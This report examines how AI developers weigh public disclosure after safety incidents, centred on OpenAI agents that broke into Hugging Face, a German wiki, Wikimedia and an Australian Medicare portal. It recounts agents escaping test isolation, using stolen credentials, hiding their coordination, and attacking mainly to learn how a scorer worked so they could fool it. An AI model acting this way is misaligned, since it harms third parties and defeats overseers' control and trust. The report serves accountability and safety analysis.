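# Public disclosure after an AI safety incident: how executives and investigators weigh company interests against the duty to inform

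## What counts as an AI safety incident, and who decides what the public learns?

Public disclosure after an AI safety incident means publishing what an AI system did, whom it harmed or could have harmed, and what its developer knew at the time. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, in server logs, staff messages and records of the system's activity. Its executives therefore decide most of what outsiders learn, unless a law or court requires disclosure or someone leaks the information.

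AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using websites, have made this harder. A chatbot's bad advice appears on the user's screen, but when an agent breaks into somebody's computers, the evidence is split between logs at each end, and neither owner can read the other's. This happened in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible.

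### Safety, security and misalignment

Definitions of an AI safety incident differ on whether harm must actually occur. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on how to report incidents that involve AI agents. Other writers include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because people can learn from them. Including near misses makes sense for agents, because the damage an agent does when it acts outside its limits can depend on what it happens to find. On this wider view, an AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its authorised limits in a way that could.

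A misalignment incident is one in which an AI system pursued something its developer or user did not want, whether or not anyone was harmed. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, grades such incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for what it did to avoid detection. Neither scale measures damage, so an agent could score high on both without hurting anyone.

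A security incident is unauthorised access to, or damage to, a computer system or its data. It is usually pictured as a malicious outsider exploiting a flaw and harming the operator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* uses this picture to distinguish security, which protects the system from outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system. The break-in at Hugging Face fits all three definitions. To Hugging Face, it looked like an ordinary security incident with an unusual attacker, but OpenAI was both the operator and the source of the attack, which no human had ordered.

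The label a company gives an incident determines which procedure its staff follow. In a security incident, responders contain the damage, revoke passwords, tell the maker of the faulty software and work out which customers need to know. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that data leaks already fit established practice, while misalignment incidents fall largely outside existing frameworks. A researcher who sees a model cheat in training may log it as a finding, to fix in the next run or write up later, and nobody has to tell anyone outside the company.

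OpenAI went through both routines before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Then the agents overloaded an internal server, and on July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident. According to its technical report, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, told the software's developer, JFrog, about the flaw on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

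The security process therefore dealt with the flaw but not the behaviour. OpenAI does not directly blame the label for this, but it concedes that agents' behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is now adding an escalation protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will clarify who has the authority to make certain decisions, including those about coordinating notifications to affected parties "where appropriate". This suggests that no one was clearly responsible for coordinating notifications in July.

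Lawmakers face the same problem of definition. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only a short list of grave events, and only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave). OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so the bill, read literally, would not have required a report on the incident its sponsors cite. The draft dates from July 13, before the incident was public, which may explain the mismatch.

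### Who answers for what

Executives decide what the company publishes and when, and they answer to the board for the result. The board is responsible for ensuring that someone supervises them. At OpenAI, that task falls to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the public. They may also be closely involved in the investigation. OpenAI, for example, says it retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its counsel. Internal investigators, mostly engineers and researchers, are responsible for getting the facts right. Their best evidence is the transcript, the record of an agent's actions and written reasoning during one run, but they seldom make the final decision about who else may read it.

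Outsiders can obtain this evidence with the company's consent or by legal compulsion. An invited investigator examines an incident on terms agreed with the company, as METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, did at OpenAI. A statutory investigator is a public body with legal power to obtain evidence and publish findings, like those that investigate air crashes in many countries. Regulators enforce rules and may learn much in confidence that they never publish. Journalists cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, and they are responsible for the accuracy of what they print. They are useful in large part because they notice what a company left out.

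An affected party is a person or organisation whose systems, data, work or safety the incident touched. Hugging Face was the main one here, and it had its own duties to the people whose data it stored. JFrog was another, as were the owners of several accounts on other services whose exposed passwords or access tokens the agents had found and used.

Notification means telling a particular recipient, often in confidence, while public disclosure means telling everyone. The two can happen weeks apart: OpenAI notified JFrog of a flaw on July 6 and publicly named the product on July 28. Some facts shared through notification are never made public. OpenAI's account uses only the name "Organization 1" for a service where the agents used a customer's account for storage. Public disclosure can also replace notification when nobody yet knows whom to notify. On July 16 Hugging Face was still working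 out whose data the intruders had reached, so it advised its whole community to replace their access tokens.

### From the attack to the August reports

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI system can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way around that isolation. OpenAI later established that between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time, but Hugging Face detected it and shut it out.

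Three days later, on July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events and several stolen credentials. The company had reported the matter to law enforcement. It said it did not know which model had powered the agents and could not yet say whether the intruders had reached customer data. It later confirmed that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. At the time of the disclosure, readers had what SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the victim's view. They did not know who the attacker was or what the motive was, and they had no reason to suspect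 a company's own test.

At first, neither company connected the breach at Hugging Face to OpenAI's systems. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, but nobody yet saw a link. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after its own intruder, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, each company had held only part of the evidence connecting the two incidents. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still reporting Hugging Face's account.

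OpenAI told Hugging Face at once and made its first public statement on July 21, only a day after learning of its role. In it, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack, named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and called its findings preliminary. The statement did not include the late-May sighting, the June 27 alert, the July 5 security incident or the number of agents that had taken part. It is unclear whether the people who drafted it knew of the earlier signs. The software developer Simon Willison counted three documents from which outsiders could piece the event together: the academic paper on ExploitGym, Hugging Face's disclosure and this statement.

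At the end of the month, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI had contributed, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post. Fortune (2026) contrasted the two. OpenAI's additions were brief but substantive. It now described the "pre-release" model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also said that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, but it still had not told the public what had happened in May.

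That happened on August 5, when two OpenAI staff members spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the talk as last-minute. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the audience learned that agents had been leaving one another notes since May and had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure weeks before reaching Hugging Face. A video followed a day later. The wait drew complaints, including from Forlini (2026), whose *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* described "three long weeks" without an in-depth account.

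OpenAI had some reason to wait, because it was still reconstructing events and a full account on July 21 would have contained errors. The invited investigators came back twice for more data and substantially revised their findings each time. But OpenAI would not have needed a full reconstruction to say that it had seen warning signs in late May, provided that the people writing the disclosure knew about them.

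On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own. OpenAI now said that agents had first written a file to the internal server on April 20, and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

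In July OpenAI had said that the models went to Hugging Face for test solutions. But after reviewing some 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared this to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. This is a more worrying kind of cheating, and the public could not have known about it until someone outside the company had read the transcripts.

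Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 to July 13, within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled those warnings.

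California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that the company misled the public about its testing, according to *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, citing NBC News, reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. If the figures are accurate, OpenAI told the state about most of these incidents without telling the public, though part of the gap may depend on what each side counts as an incident.

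Employees of the company whose agents had caused the incident were best placed to tell Hugging Face's users what had happened, but anything they published could be cited in a complaint like California's. The users needed the facts most urgently, and until July 21 they did not know which company to ask.

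## What does a company stand to lose by speaking, and what by staying silent?

Executives who publish an incident risk losing money and customers, and they give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If they keep quiet, they may lose nothing, but if somebody finds out, they may lose more than they would have by speaking. Their decision therefore depends heavily on how likely they think discovery is. It also depends on who is harmed by a delay, because much of the harm can fall on people outside the company.

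### The pressures on executives

Share sales involve the largest sums. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and was valued at about $1.5 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) notes that investors bought despite fears of an AI bubble and public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods. News of a serious incident in the weeks before the sale would have increased that anxiety while buyers were deciding what to pay.

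OpenAI has not listed its shares. On June 29, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might wait until 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By December 1, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it hoped. The Hugging Face break-in may not explain all of this, because the talk of a delay came three weeks before OpenAI admitted its role, and investors could have many other reasons to hesitate at that price.

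A company about to sell shares has a reason to hold back bad news until the sale closes, but buyers in the United States can sue if the prospectus omits an important fact. Anthropic will also need investors' confidence for years. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

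Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He was talking about the pace of training and deployment, not disclosure, but Anthropic's structure gives him some room to resist pressure over disclosure too. The co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot remove executives for either publishing bad news or hiding it.

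A company that speaks publicly risks lawsuits, because its account gives plaintiffs dates and admissions to quote. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), companies that conceal a cyberattack probably do so to avoid litigation, though they usually say the attack was too minor to report.

Silence can also lead to lawsuits. IR Impact's *Serve bad news fast* (2011) describes a working paper by Dain Donelson and colleagues on companies that were about to miss analysts' earnings forecasts. Those that waited until the last few weeks of the quarter to warn investors were 45 times more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit than those that did so in the first few weeks. The researchers could not see when each company had learned the bad news, so some may have warned investors late because they found out late. But managers who have been through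 such a lawsuit also seem to conclude that it is safer to disclose bad news early. Billings et al. (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, found that these managers went on to forecast bad earnings news earlier and more often, and good news later and less often.

Regulators can open an inquiry because of a disclosure and widen it as they learn more. They can also punish omissions. In 2023, California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, the state said, Cruise had withheld footage of a crash. Where the law sets a deadline for reporting, executives must tell the regulator and can choose only whether to tell anyone else. They may also worry that a disclosure will strengthen the case for new laws, such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

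After an incident, customers who run the developer's agents on their own systems will want to know whether the same thing could happen to them. The developer might lose a contract by answering frankly, but a customer who first hears of the problem from a journalist has reason to doubt the developer's other assurances.

A developer that publishes its incidents can look less safe than a rival that has just as many and says nothing. A full account may also give rivals technical information about an unreleased model or the design of a test. This worry is legitimate, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is withholding a trade secret or an embarrassment. For example, readers cannot judge whether OpenAI's unpublished prompt contains either one.

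Staff often own shares, so the people who know most about an incident can lose money when it becomes public. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to 365. This gives employees a reason to hope nothing bad comes out before then. But some people join AI companies because they worry about safety, and they may resign or talk to a journalist if they think executives are hiding something.

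Insiders may also sell shares before the public learns of an incident. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied share trading by managers whose companies had suffered cyberattacks. Managers with discretion over disclosure tended to trade on attacks they were withholding, but they were less likely to do so where state law clearly required them to report.

### Share prices after a data breach

Economists use event studies to estimate what bad news costs a company, comparing its share price after an announcement with the movement of the whole market. AI safety incidents at listed companies are too few and too recent for such studies, so the closest evidence comes from data breaches. Early studies disagreed about whether a breach moves the share price. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that a company's first publicly disclosed hack lowered its returns only briefly but affected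 its policies for up to five years.

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) argues that most earlier research missed the worst cases because it relied on attacks that companies had chosen to disclose. The paper examines 276 incidents at 156 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. In 143, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company said nothing for at least two days after learning of the attack, and outsiders then found out.

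Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company promptly disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% after outsiders discovered one the company had hidden. When the company had kept quiet for at least two weeks, the fall was 4.83%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 0.72% is about $11 billion and 3.56% is about $53 billion. But Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price, so effects of this size could easily be indistinguishable from a new stock's ordinary swings.

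Investors may well punish a company for hiding an attack, but the gap between the two figures also reflects how severe the attacks were. Companies disclosed the milder attacks and withheld the worse ones, judging by the type of data involved, the number of records stolen and the companies' own estimates of the damage. Nobody can count the attacks that never became public, and those did not lower the companies' share prices at all.

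Amir and colleagues explain this pattern with a model that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors know that a silent company might be hiding an attack, so they value every silent company slightly lower. The discount equals the probability that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager who learns of an attack discloses it only if disclosure would lower the share price by less than this discount.

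The researchers used the threshold to work out how suspicious investors have to be before managers will speak. They assumed that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, which puts the threshold at twice the average fall, or 1.44%. Dividing this by 3.56%, their estimate of the average damage from a hidden attack, suggests that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. The true figure would be higher if part of the 3.56% fall was a punishment for hiding the attack. The researchers also treated the 47 attacks that outsiders discovered as typical of attacks that nobody discovered.

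Managers appear just as reluctant to disclose bad news about ordinary financial matters. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers release good news early but hold back bad news, the bad news should surprise investors more when it arrives. They found that share prices did react more strongly to bad news than to good news when companies changed their dividends or issued earnings forecasts, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. *The Effect of News*, a short review of their paper, reports that the difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that stops companies from giving important information to favoured investors first. That fits the idea that managers had been leaking good news.

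This evidence is indirect, because Kothari and colleagues could not observe what managers knew or when. *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019) uses short selling, in which investors profit when a share price falls, as a sign that managers were holding private bad news, counting only the short selling that other factors did not explain. Companies with more of this unexplained short selling disclosed less bad news, which again suggests withholding. The tendency was weaker at companies with a higher risk of litigation and stronger where managers had more to gain from supporting the share price. An AI developer preparing to list its shares may well have both the litigation risk and the incentive to support the price.

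AI developers only partly resemble the companies in these studies. OpenAI has no daily share price, so bad news affects its valuation when it next raises money, perhaps months later, and large investors can ask questions in private before they commit. In a data breach, the company is usually the victim of an outside attacker, while in an AI safety incident its own product may have done the damage, which casts doubt on what it sells. This could make investors react more strongly, but some might see a successful break-in as proof of a powerful model and value the company more highly. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

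The chance of discovery also depends on the kind of incident. After a data breach, hackers sometimes publish what they stole, and customers notice when criminals use their credit cards. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company may notice, as Hugging Face did. But if an agent misbehaves inside the developer's own systems, there may be no outsider to notice, and the public will probably learn of it only if the company or one of its employees discloses it.

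### Whether it helps to confess first

Public relations advisers have long recommended "stealing thunder", which means confessing before somebody else exposes you. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 1,573 undergraduates, nearly all in Canada (*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, 2024). The students read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. Some learned of the misconduct from a third party and others from the politician or doctor himself.

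In the main experiment, which had 201 participants, students rated the politician's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when a third party exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. Across all six experiments, confession had a small positive effect on trustworthiness (r = 0.13) and credibility (r = 0.09). The source of the news explained less than 2% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings.

Trust rose further when the man explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem. The researchers suggest this option for people who have to speak before they know all the facts. A company in OpenAI's position in July could have explained, for instance, how its staff had traced the attack. But such an explanation helps the company's reputation more than it helps the people affected by the incident, who need to know which passwords to change.

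Experiments on companies suggest that the benefit of disclosing bad news has limits. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) found in three experiments that people trusted a company more, and were more willing to choose it, when it revealed bad news about itself, but only if the company already had a poor reputation. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that self-disclosure worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, but readers of a large AI company's blog probably are aware of this.

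Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which people gave more credit for a confession when exposure had seemed unlikely. If the same holds for companies, OpenAI's July 21 statement should have earned little credit, because Hugging Face's own evidence already pointed to OpenAI. In any case, students' ratings of a fictional doctor are a poor guide to how a bank or hospital chooses its software.

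### A worked example

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company D in lost business, legal fees and a lower valuation. If the company conceals the incident and someone exposes it, the company pays D plus a further cost, S, for having hidden it. If the probability of exposure is p, silence costs p × (D + S) on average, so it is cheaper than disclosure only if p is below D / (D + S).

With invented values of D = 100 and S = 300, that threshold is 100 / 400, or 25%. An executive who cares only about the company's expected costs will stay silent if the chance of exposure is below 25% and speak if it is higher.

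Secrets are hard to keep when many people know them, so the chance of exposure can exceed 25%. Suppose that 100 employees know about the incident and that each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so p is about 63%. The company would then lose about 254 on average by staying silent, compared with 100 by disclosing. With these numbers, concealment stops being worthwhile once 29 people know.

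The data breach figures offer a rough check. If D were 0.72% of the company's value and D + S were 3.56%, the threshold would be about 20%. This is probably too low, because the hidden attacks were worse, so disclosing them would have cost more than 0.72%. It also measures something different from the 40% estimate above, which describes what investors already suspect rather than the chance that a particular secret gets out.

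The calculation so far leaves out harm to people outside the company. Suppose the delay causes them harm of H = 60, perhaps because they keep using stolen passwords they would otherwise have replaced. This harm occurs whether or not anyone later exposes the company. If executives had to count it, silence would cost p × (D + S) + H, and would be cheaper than disclosure only if p were below (D − H) / (D + S), which is 40 / 400, or 10%.

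When the chance of exposure is between 10% and 25%, silence costs the company less than disclosure but costs more in total once harm to outsiders is counted. In the example, the chance falls in this range when between 11 and 28 people know the secret. A law that made the company pay for the harm would make disclosure cheaper for the company too. A fine for late disclosure would do the same if it were large enough and regulators could reliably detect the delay. If H were greater than D, silence would cost more in total even with no chance of exposure.

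### What the example leaves out

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that employees act independently. Colleagues share the same managers, contracts and loyalties, and they watch what happens to the first person who speaks. Suppose that at nine companies out of ten no employee would talk, while at the tenth each employee has a 10% chance of talking. The average employee still has a 1% chance of revealing the secret, but p, the chance that it gets out, falls from 63% to about 10%, and silence is again the better choice for the company. An executive who can make staff afraid to speak therefore gains more than the simple calculation implies.

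The example also treats the company as if it were one person, but executives can face personal risks whether they conceal an incident or disclose it. A US jury convicted Uber's former security chief over his part in hiding a data breach. If executives disclose an incident that happened under their supervision, the board may dismiss them over it. An executive can therefore have good reason to hide something that the company would be better off publishing, or the reverse.

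An executive's tenure matters because secrets can take years to come out. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, it reaches 41% after five years, above the 25% threshold. An executive who plans to leave in two years faces only a 19% chance of exposure before then. Pay can have a similar effect. Cheng, Cho and Kim's *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* uses the term "pay duration" for the average time before a manager fully owns a year's pay. An executive who can sell shares soon has less to fear from a scandal in five years.

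In most cases, executives have options between telling everything and telling nothing. They can notify an affected party in confidence, or publish the attack and leave out the earlier warnings. They usually don't know D, S or p when they have to decide, and a wrong statement does damage of its own.

Finally, a company may have more than one unreported incident. If it has 50, and each independently has a 2% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Executives who judge each incident separately would stay silent every time, because 2% is far below 25%. But once one incident is public, investigators can ask about all the others.

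## What happened when companies disclosed late or incompletely?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each admitted that their AI agents used or entered other people's systems without permission. Some published the news themselves, while others spoke only after a journalist had found out. The two best documented cases are OpenAI's. People familiar with the one involving a German wiki talked to Reuters, and the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the one involving an Australian health portal. The consequences of late disclosure are easier to see in the older Cruise and Uber cases, because courts and regulators have largely finished with them.

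### The German wiki

According to a reconstruction by outside researchers, OpenAI gave a group of agents a timed task in May 2026 that involved looking up facts on the web. The agents were supposed to only read web pages, but they found a way to post on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the first successful post to May 24 and puts the total at roughly 17,000, under more than 3,700 names. The agents shared answers and tips on how to cheat, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

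It is unclear when OpenAI found out, and its statement gave no date. On June 21, somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site, and the posts stopped the next day. The researchers infer that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, September 4), Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago". Both accounts could be right, because employees may have stopped the agents in June without telling anyone senior until later.

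OpenAI told at least one public body about the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report, but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI had told a regulator while keeping the matter from the public if the report arrived before September 4, but if it arrived later, the Commission may have learned about the wiki from the press.

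After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, dates OpenAI's reply to August 31 and argues that one of the questions clearly covered the wiki incident. By then OpenAI had published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which did not mention the wiki incident.

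Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the posts in late August. Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off. They were searching the open web for signs of stray agents, and according to Mowshowitz, they got some of their ideas by asking OpenAI's own model, Sol, where it would look. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

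OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. The company said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written it up in the documents it publishes about its models. It said it had handled the Hugging Face attack under its security procedures because the attack harmed other people's security, and had gone public the day after learning of its role. It saw the wiki as another instance of behaviour it had already described. It added that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised a framework within weeks.

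This defence has some merit. OpenAI has signed a European code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes. But the wiki also showed that agents could misbehave while looking up facts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so readers could still assume that agents doing ordinary work would behave. Mowshowitz, who calls OpenAI's silence a cover-up, concedes that the wiki revealed no new capabilities, but he thinks the public needed to know that a harmless task could lead to such behaviour.

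Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. If Olejnik is right, OpenAI had reason to follow its security routine in this case too.

The role of OpenAI's lawyers is also disputed. Four people told Reuters that some of the company's investigators had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident." The denial doesn't address whether anyone else resisted. Nolan goes further than the September 4 story and writes that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet.

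Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That claim is hard to assess. If OpenAI's staff noticed the agents on June 21, they had less than three weeks before the attack began, and what they knew did not lead them to prevent it. Public disclosure might have brought enough outside pressure to stop the tests, but they would have had to stop before the attack began.

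The story prompted other people to search, and by September 10, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Many of the finds are small and unconfirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to a particular company.

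The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, checked its own systems and announced on October 5 that OpenAI's agents had been active on them too. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests in areas ordinary readers do not see, though a few were potentially malicious. The agents' heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one Wikimedia service in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its data, but complained about the work of finding out whose agents they were. If OpenAI knew about the activity, it could have spared the foundation some of that work by getting in touch first.

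### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicines. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), the agent tried to get figures from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent broke in. It read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. The portal holds totals for researchers, not individual patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information.

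OpenAI did not notice the break-in for almost eight weeks. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the company discovered it on August 11 during a review of past agent activity, which it began after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. At 2.42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19.

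The government did not want OpenAI to tell the public first. On September 18, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether the company was going to disclose the breach publicly. The agency's head of cybersecurity later texted that he would ask OpenAI to agree that it "will not put anything in public domain" unless both sides consented. The portal was already offline, so publicity was less likely to help another intruder, but the agency was still checking its logs to see whether OpenAI's account was complete.

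Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, Australian time, SBS News reported that morning in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He had already complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that emailing a public mailbox was an unacceptable way to notify a government.

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected parties, but had learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says staff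 chose the mailbox because they thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

The investigation would have been a better reason for waiting if Services Australia had needed the results to act. OpenAI's email described the flaw, listed what the agent had read and offered a briefing. OpenAI may have needed weeks to establish that the agent had not seen patients' records, but Services Australia could have closed the portal in August if OpenAI had told it about the flaw alone.

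The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government nonetheless set up a taskforce, which will examine whether anyone committed a crime, and is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has now confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. Kwon said OpenAI had told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

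Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI therefore disclosed a breach it might have been able to keep secret, and the public criticism was mostly about the delay. Another company could conclude that it should report sooner, or that it should not report at all.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

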